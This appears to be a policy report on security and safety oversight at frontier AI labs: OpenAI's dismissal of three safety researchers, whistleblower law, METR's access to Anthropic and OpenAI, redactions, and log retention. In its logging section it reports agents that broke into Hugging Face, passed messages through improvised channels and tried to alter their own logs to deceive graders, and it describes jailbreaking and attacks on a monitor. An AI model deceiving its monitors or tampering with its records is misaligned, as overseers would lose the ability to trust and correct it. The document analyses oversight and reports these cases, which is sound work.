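An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the size of the group matters. Suppose each person with access to a project leaks its secrets with a chance of 0.0005 and reports a hazard in it with a chance of 0.02, independently of everyone else. For n people:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.9995ⁿ

chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

A company could also choose reviewers who have the time and training to look for hazards. Suppose each reviewer has a 0.15 chance of reporting a hazard and is as likely to leak as anyone else.

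| Who has access | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone reports the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 200 employees | 9.5% | 98% |
| 10 employees | 0.5% | 18% |
| 10 chosen reviewers | 0.5% | 80% |
| 10 employees and 10 chosen reviewers | 1.0% | 84% |

Cutting access from 200 employees to ten lowers the chance of a leak by nine percentage points and the chance of a report by 80 points. On these numbers, the cut makes sense only if a leak would do at least about nine times as much harm as an unreported hazard. Adding ten reviewers restores most of the lost chance of a report and raises the chance of a leak by only half a percentage point.

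Assuming that people decide independently whether to report a problem overstates the chance that someone in a large group will do so. Colleagues have the same managers and often the same blind spots, and each may assume that somebody else has already reported the problem. Suppose that in three cases out of ten, nobody dares to report because the company has just fired people who spoke up. Then the chance of a report is 69% with 200 employees and 56% with ten reviewers, and adding more people cannot raise it above 70%.

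Leaks are also not independent of one another. A flaw in the login system can expose every account at once, and then it hardly matters whether ten people have access or 200. Spies may also prefer to recruit the chosen reviewers over ordinary employees, because the reviewers can see several projects.

The calculation also counts a report as a success even if nobody acts on it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI had enough people who could see the hazard, but they could not get the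 company to change its tests.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a report from The Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account of what led to the firings.

Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. He said he discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive at OpenAI. After OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it, he also sent it, without company secrets, to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. Korbak wrote to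 Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", but within weeks the company was looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

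OpenAI says the three safety researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers admitted in their public letter. It gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

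The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.
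- Balesni says that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as calling the dismissals "pretextual".
- Wang says that OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with the access itself.

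It remains disputed what information, if any, reached outsiders, and whether the researchers broke rules that existed at the time. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still developing its policies on outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry. Both accounts could be partly right, because someone can use a forbidden channel without passing on a secret. OpenAI may also have evidence it has not published.

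Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect a conversation if someone later steals the phone. But they also made the dispute harder to settle, because they deleted the record that could have shown whether he shared a secret.

Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds. An employee who can't tell what the three did wrong will find it safest to avoid outsiders altogether.

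Constantin reports that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have answered publicly, and the researchers do not seem to have sued.

The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. This has not happened. On 16 November, OpenAI named METR as one of four outside assessors. But the AI commentator Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers consider the new programme a retreat from the "employee-like access" that the company had promised.

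### Whistleblower law and trade secrets

OpenAI's exit agreements caused an earlier dispute over what its employees could say. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left the company in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. The advocates Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

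In July 2024, insiders objected that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require employees to get permission before taking a concern to a regulator. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports, and published its whistleblowing policy in October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that the policy offered few specific protections. It also noted that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

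California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly addresses the complaint that whistleblower protections don't cover lawful risks. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes an engineer who happens to find a hazard in someone else's code. In compartmentalized companies, the employees who see a hazard most clearly may therefore lack this protection.

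The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report dangers to public safety or security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

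The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee could report a failure to do this as a breach. These rules are probably of little use to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

| Law | What it protects | To whom one may speak | Trade secrets |
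|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law, by staff who manage such risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, certain colleagues who can investigate | No stated exception, so a report to these people can apparently include them |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US, pending) | Reports of security weaknesses, violations and neglected dangers, by staff and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors | Apparently no separate rule |
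| AI Act and Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Reports of breaches of the AI Act, by a wide range of workers | The employer's own channel, public authorities, and in limited cases the public | Covered if the person reasonably thinks that revealing them is necessary to expose the breach |

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But it may not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists or research organisations.

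None of these laws would clearly protect an American employee who gives a trade secret to METR. The limit is defensible, because an employee could otherwise pass any secret to any group that claimed to work on safety. But few government offices could judge whether a new architecture is dangerous, and employees need their employer's permission to share such secrets with the outsiders who best understand the problem.

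SB 53 could also protect someone in Korbak's position because it covers concerns that an employee raises with superiors. A dismissed employee would first have to show that such a warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. This helps because, as Sayidali and colleagues emphasise, almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. But the employee still has to be willing to sue, and the warning has to concern a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53.

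Congress may replace some of this protection. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would protect whistleblowers nationally but suspend state rules aimed at AI development for three years. If the suspension covered SB 53, employees' protection would depend on how well the federal version was written.

### Reviewers, a route to the board and written rules

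The most direct remedy is to let a few reviewers see every project and look for hazards, while each project stays closed to most employees. In the illustration, ten such reviewers restored most of the lost reports, but only because each was several times as likely as an ordinary employee to report a problem. To be that likely to report, reviewers need time, expertise and protection from the managers whose projects they criticise. If a project's head can choose or dismiss its reviewers, they may all stay silent for the same reason.

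Safety experts from other industries might help AI developers. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Zvi agrees that AI companies need such people but doubts that their methods would be enough for systems much more capable than today's. Even so, someone who has spent years investigating near misses would probably be better at finding faults in test procedures than a researcher who hasn't.

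Employees should be able to take a warning to the board if executives reject it, as they reportedly did before the Hugging Face breach. Board members already have a right to the company's secrets, so an employee can describe a dangerous design to them without leaking it. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, and inform officers and directors at least quarterly. An urgent concern could not wait for a quarterly report, so employees also need a direct contact on the board.

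Such a route works only if employees can use it without their managers finding out. When a law firm investigated the conduct of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, employees had no confidential way to give it information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In a small compartment, even an anonymous report may identify its author, because only a few people could have known the facts. A company can reduce this problem by giving cross-compartment reviewers regular access to every project, so that a report could also have come from one of them. The route also depends on the board being willing to overrule the chief executive.

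Written rules for talking with auditors would have prevented part of the dispute at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except for certain categories, such as model architectures, which it said have a high risk of leaking. Employees can follow this rule without asking permission each time. But it also stops them from sharing the designs that Balesni and Korbak worried about. Anthropic could reduce this problem by letting employees tell METR how a design affects the model's behaviour, for example that the model writes down less of its reasoning, without explaining how the design works.

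OpenAI's rules for its new assessors are more restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This protects the company's secrets, but OpenAI also learns who wants to talk. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but an assessor has to know whom to ask for, and this option doesn't help an employee who wants to warn an assessor without OpenAI knowing.

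Good rules would also name an approved channel for these conversations and specify how long it keeps messages. The company could encrypt the messages and give the key to someone outside its management, such as an independent director, who would open them only if a dispute arose. This would protect conversations from thieves about as well as Signal does, as long as that person keeps the key secure. It would also preserve the kind of evidence that OpenAI and the three researchers now lack. Written rules cost less than the other remedies and require no change in the law, so every developer that works with outside auditors should have them before the next investigation begins.

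## Giving outside evaluators access to confidential systems

Outside evaluators need good evidence to judge risk well, but developers withhold much of that evidence even from their own staff. Showing it to outsiders adds to the risk of a leak. Evaluators also tend to work with several developers, so one break-in at an evaluator could expose secrets from all of them.

### Break-ins at METR

*Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two security incidents at METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident. In one of them, in March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server when a bug silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a huge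 number of tokens, and because the models' developer had donated the credits, so the account had no spending limit.

In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models scanned METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, which mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the bug. The hackers had briefly probed the viewer, but METR believes they never found the bug.

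METR compartmentalizes confidential information, as developers do. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) explains that only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its outputs, and that they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". Staff should not confirm that they lack access to a model, because a listener could then work out by elimination which ones they can access. These rules limited the damage in March, since the careless researcher had no access to sensitive models. They helped less in May, when sensitive data had ended up in the wrong database. Even a careful evaluator may be easier to break into than a frontier developer, which is a good reason to keep the evidence on the developer's machines and have the evaluator examine it there.

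### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers have lacked shared terms for how much access an evaluation involves. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send requests and read answers | System prompt, list of safeguards | Minor updates, low-risk models |
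| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see token probabilities and some internal activity, and fine-tune the model | Share of hazardous training data, accuracy of filters | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also see and change all internal activity, and test the classifiers separately | Full internal test reports, make-up of the training data | Step changes, or when the release depends on the result |

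Deeper access makes an evaluation more rigorous, partly because the evaluator no longer has to wait for rare behaviour to appear. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access will probably miss it:

chance of seeing the answer in 1,000 attempts = 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = about 9.5%

An evaluator who can read the probability of each token can calculate the chance of that answer directly:

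P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × ...

But the same probabilities can reveal part of the model's design. A language model calculates its scores for many thousands of possible tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough scores can work out how long that list is. At AL3, an evaluator might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

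Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks. An evaluator can study a model's internal activity through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each visitor opened. Attestable audits go further by running tests inside a secure enclave, but they can't replace interviewing staff or asking why a test failed. Charnock and colleagues base their optimism on practice in other industries, not on measured leak rates, so METR's two incidents are useful evidence that the precautions must also cover the evaluator's own systems.

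Their scheme has three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving evaluators more time reveals few extra secrets, so it adds less security risk than any other improvement a developer can offer, though it may delay a release. More time can't replace deeper access, because some backdoors are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, however long the evaluator looks.

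### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes this as the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
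|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact passages and evaluators can challenge this publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

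Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. The six METR staff also work separately from their colleagues, who cannot see what the six learn.

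The company laptops presumably keep most of the evidence on Anthropic's systems, which is useful because hackers targeted METR in May. But a company can usually monitor its own laptops, so an employee who wanted to warn METR privately might not feel safe using them. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

The exclusion of architecture matters most because it covers the kind of design that worried Balesni and Korbak. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. But METR cannot ask about a new design it has never heard of, so Anthropic's staff would have to bring it up.

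Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. METR accepts no payment for its work but does accept free model access and tokens, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Money is probably not the main concern, because METR's *Updates* list about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August. METR could pay for its own tokens, but it needs Anthropic's permission to work in Anthropic's offices, so it has more reason to fear losing that access than losing free tokens.

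### METR's work at OpenAI

OpenAI gave METR far less time to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The team worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total (Willison, 2026). Willison found new details in METR's account, while OpenAI's own report mostly repeated what the company had already said in a talk. Six days can therefore be enough to establish that something happened, since one recovered message can prove that agents cooperated. It is much less likely to be enough to rule out further misbehaviour, because that means searching everything the agents wrote.

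OpenAI later gave outsiders access for a narrower task. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, with a similar result.

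As with a jailbreak, there is good reason to keep the details private until the developer has fixed the vulnerability. Secrecy serves both security and safety in this case, because both intruders and misbehaving agents could learn from the report. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, shows that access also depends on whether staff feel free to use it.

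### How METR judges redactions

Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a missing passage contained a supplier's name or evidence that the report's conclusion is wrong. METR tries to solve this by reading the full text and telling readers how much the redactions matter.

METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would deliberately undermine the people using it. METR judged whether the redactions were appropriate on balance. One of the confidential facts was how much more effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, Anthropic had used for each new model. Anthropic's case relied partly on the new model resembling earlier ones, so METR could use this information to check a claim that the public could not.

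For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a version with five passages of non-public text, according to METR's full review (2026). The summary of that review lists "adequacy of information" among the subjects assessed, and METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Whether a report contains adequate information is a separate question from whether its redactions were justified, because a company can have good reasons for removing a passage and still leave readers too little to judge the conclusion.

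The method worked best in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence could appear in the public version, but had no editorial control over that version. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR to have judged this honestly lose little by not seeing the redacted information.

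Companies can withhold evidence without redacting it. METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions there, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR did not judge whether leaving this material out was appropriate. According to its summary (2026), it did find that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

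METR's practice suggests four questions to ask about a redacted report:

1. Did the reviewer read everything that the company removed?
2. Does the conclusion depend on it?
3. Did the company have to justify each removal under a category fixed in advance?
4. Can the reviewer object in public?

### The acceleration study

METR's next project at Anthropic tested these rules because the most useful evidence was also the most secret. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They saw test scores of unreleased models, computing figures, internal surveys and records of who had contributed what, and they interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

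This work was separate from that of the six embedded evaluators, and its terms were less favourable to METR. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people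 answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can check some of these findings better than others.

| Finding | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Scores of released models now, and those of the newest ones only after release |
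| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Little, because it rests on Anthropic's internal figures |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Little, and METR is unsure of it |
| METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, according to METR, as quoted by Zvi. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. In a statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. METR added that its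 own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

The public still learned things it could not have found out alone. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other confidential data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times given earlier in the document accompanying Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, because it included newer, unreleased models.

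### Security, safety or business?

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what drove the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He described this as a tradeoff and said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice.

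Security concerns explain little of this. Most of the evidence that METR describes, such as test scores and research efficiency, would not help anyone steal the weights or tamper with training. The records of which employees had contributed most are an exception, because spies could use them to choose whom to bribe or hack.

McCandlish's roadmap argument is about safety, and it is sound but incomplete. If faster progress is dangerous, then teaching rivals to go faster is dangerous too. But, as with the hidden restriction in Fable 5, a purely commercial motive could have produced the same result. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it more reasons to control what investors and competitors learned. Withholding the analysis of bottlenecks also has a safety drawback, because governments that cannot see it will find it harder to prepare for faster progress.

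One way to tell the motives apart would be to offer the full report to people who could not use it to build a competing model. Zvi supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The company could also show the report to a second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms. This would add some risk of a leak but would not show rivals how to build a competing model, so McCandlish's argument would not easily explain a refusal. There is no sign that Anthropic has refused such a request.

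Anthropic could also redact more selectively. A hypothetical statement such as "better algorithms caused a third of the speedup" would reveal much less to a rival than a description of the algorithms. A roadmap also loses value as methods change, so Anthropic could commit to publishing parts of the evidence after a year or two. Some conflict would remain, because a figure showing which line of research succeeded helps rivals even without the method.

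### What readers can infer from hidden evidence

A conclusion can be informative even when its evidence is secret, but how informative depends on how often the evaluator is wrong. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that progress has sharply accelerated. Suppose also that METR would report an acceleration 90% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. After reading the report, the reader should believe in the acceleration with a probability of

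0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = about 66%

If METR could publish the evidence, other experts might catch three quarters of the false alarms before readers relied on them, cutting the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. A report that passed their checks would then raise the reader's belief to about 89%. On these numbers, secrecy makes a report much less convincing but not worthless.

Nobody outside METR knows its error rate. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. But two Anthropic employees collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR considers them the best-informed people on the subject, but if they shared a mistaken assumption, METR may have adopted it too.

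Anthropic could remove evidence but not the conclusion. In the first tier, the company can block a whole report, which makes even the published ones harder to interpret. If evaluators write ten reviews and the company blocks the three critical ones, the public sees seven favourable reviews and no sign of the others. A heavily redacted report that the company could not block can therefore be better evidence than a complete one that needed its permission.

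The overall pace deserves more weight than the explanations for it. The estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration rests on evidence that readers mostly cannot see, and METR warns that its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The figure for the overall pace also has limits, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, finished between July and October, that contributed to METR's findings. If Anthropic releases them, outsiders can test part of that figure by running their own benchmarks to see whether the models are as strong as the report implied.

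## Logging and monitoring that collect sensitive data

Evaluators and investigators get much of their evidence from logs, the stored records of what models, users and employees did. The same log can expose a criminal customer, an intruder or a misbehaving model, so it serves both safety and security. But it also puts many secrets in one place, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

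### What the logs contain

| Record | What it can expose | Secrets it may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts and the model's outputs | Misuse, jailbreaks, stolen accounts | Health, legal and financial details, customers' code and plans |
| Agents' commands and their results | Break-ins, deleted files, escapes from a test | Passwords, keys, layout of internal networks |
| Chain of thought | Plans to cheat or deceive | Anything the model has read, and reasoning that rivals want |
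| Employees' use of internal models | Spying, tampering, careless handling of secrets | Research plans, unreleased designs, private worries |

Logs become more sensitive as models turn into agents. A chatbot's log contains what the user chose to type, while an agent's log also contains whatever the agent opened, such as a settings file with a password in it. Logs that include chain of thought are also commercially sensitive, because a thief who copied them would get the reasoning that developers hide from users partly to hinder distillation.

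### What developers use them for

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps making small changes to the same prompt, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through. Bigger operations leave evidence across more requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

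Developers are also monitoring more of their internal AI use. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* set the goal of monitoring chain of thought wherever a model is connected to tools, including in training runs, evaluations and employees' coding agents. By November, monitoring covered all internal deployments that use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August report sets a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

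Investigators need stored text, even though a monitor can read text as it appears without storing it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the incident, and that agents had occasionally learned to pass messages through improvised channels. OpenAI could not have searched for behaviour that no monitor had been built to catch if it had kept only the alerts.

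The search also found agents that had tried to erase or alter their own message logs to deceive the automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. If one had, the safety team would have been studying a false record. Safety monitoring therefore depends on keeping logs where the monitored model cannot write to them.

Logs also do not help if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

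### How the store becomes a target

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, September 2026) reported that independent researchers had found flaws that would let them read ChatGPT users' chat logs. The one flaw that the article explains worked only on a device that an attacker had already compromised, so it exposed one user at a time, and OpenAI has fixed it. Fortune (2024) reported a similar earlier flaw in the Mac version of ChatGPT, which saved conversations unencrypted on the user's computer until an engineer pointed this out.

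Neither flaw exposed a central store of logs, which would have been far worse. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held over a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. The bug in METR's transcript viewer was a smaller accident of the same kind.

How much an intruder can take from a central store depends on how long the developer keeps the text:

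conversations exposed = conversations per day × (days kept + days the intruder stays)

Zero retention reduces the loss from an intrusion but does not prevent it, because the intruder can still read new conversations as they arrive. If a service handles 100,000 conversations a day and an intruder has access for five days, zero retention exposes 500,000 conversations, while 30-day retention exposes 3.5 million, including the 3 million already stored.

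Courts can also order companies to keep logs. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted the material as evidence. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, and OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September. A court can therefore override a company's promise to delete text after 30 days, a risk the company avoids if it never stores the text.

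### What a 30-day window catches

Suppose a thief steals a company's key to a model and makes one request on each of 15 days. One request asks how a certain remote login system works, another asks for a script that lists the machines on a network, and so on. Administrators ask for such things too, but suppose that each request is twice as likely to come from a thief as from an employee. If thieves control one account in 10,000, then

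odds of a thief after one request = 2 to 9,999, or about 0.02%

odds of a thief after 15 requests = 2¹⁵ to 9,999, or about 77%

With zero retention, the safeguard assesses each request alone and assigns it a 0.02% chance of theft, which is far too low to justify an alarm. Retaining requests for 30 days lets the system assess all 15 together and raise an alarm.

The example overstates the window's usefulness because it assumes that each request is independent evidence. A security tester whom the company had hired might send all 15, so somebody still has to ask the customer. A thief can also avoid detection by spreading out the requests. At one request every ten days, the window holds only three, and the chance of theft appears to be about 0.08%.

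The developer could get the same 77% by keeping a running score for each account and discarding the text. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results even under zero-retention contracts. Keeping only scores avoids part of the conflict between detection and privacy, but only for patterns that the developer thought of in advance. Once the text is deleted, the developer can't run new tests on it or, after an alarm, read it to see what the thief did.

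### Retention terms in late 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic finished an internal study of how new data-retention rules could improve its safeguards, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. On 9 June, it began requiring 30-day retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, even for organisations that had zero-retention arrangements. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's admission that the policy would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

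In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero retention and previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read the text. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft had meanwhile restricted its own employees' use of Anthropic's models. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which moves the logs to the customer's own cloud storage. The public beta opened in November.

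| Service | Who keeps the text | What the developer still gets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plans | Anthropic, for up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Flagged chats for up to two years |
| Mythos-class models, standard terms | Anthropic or its cloud partner, for 30 days | Flagged text, which approved staff can read and which may stay longer |
| Mythos-class models, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | An alert without the text |
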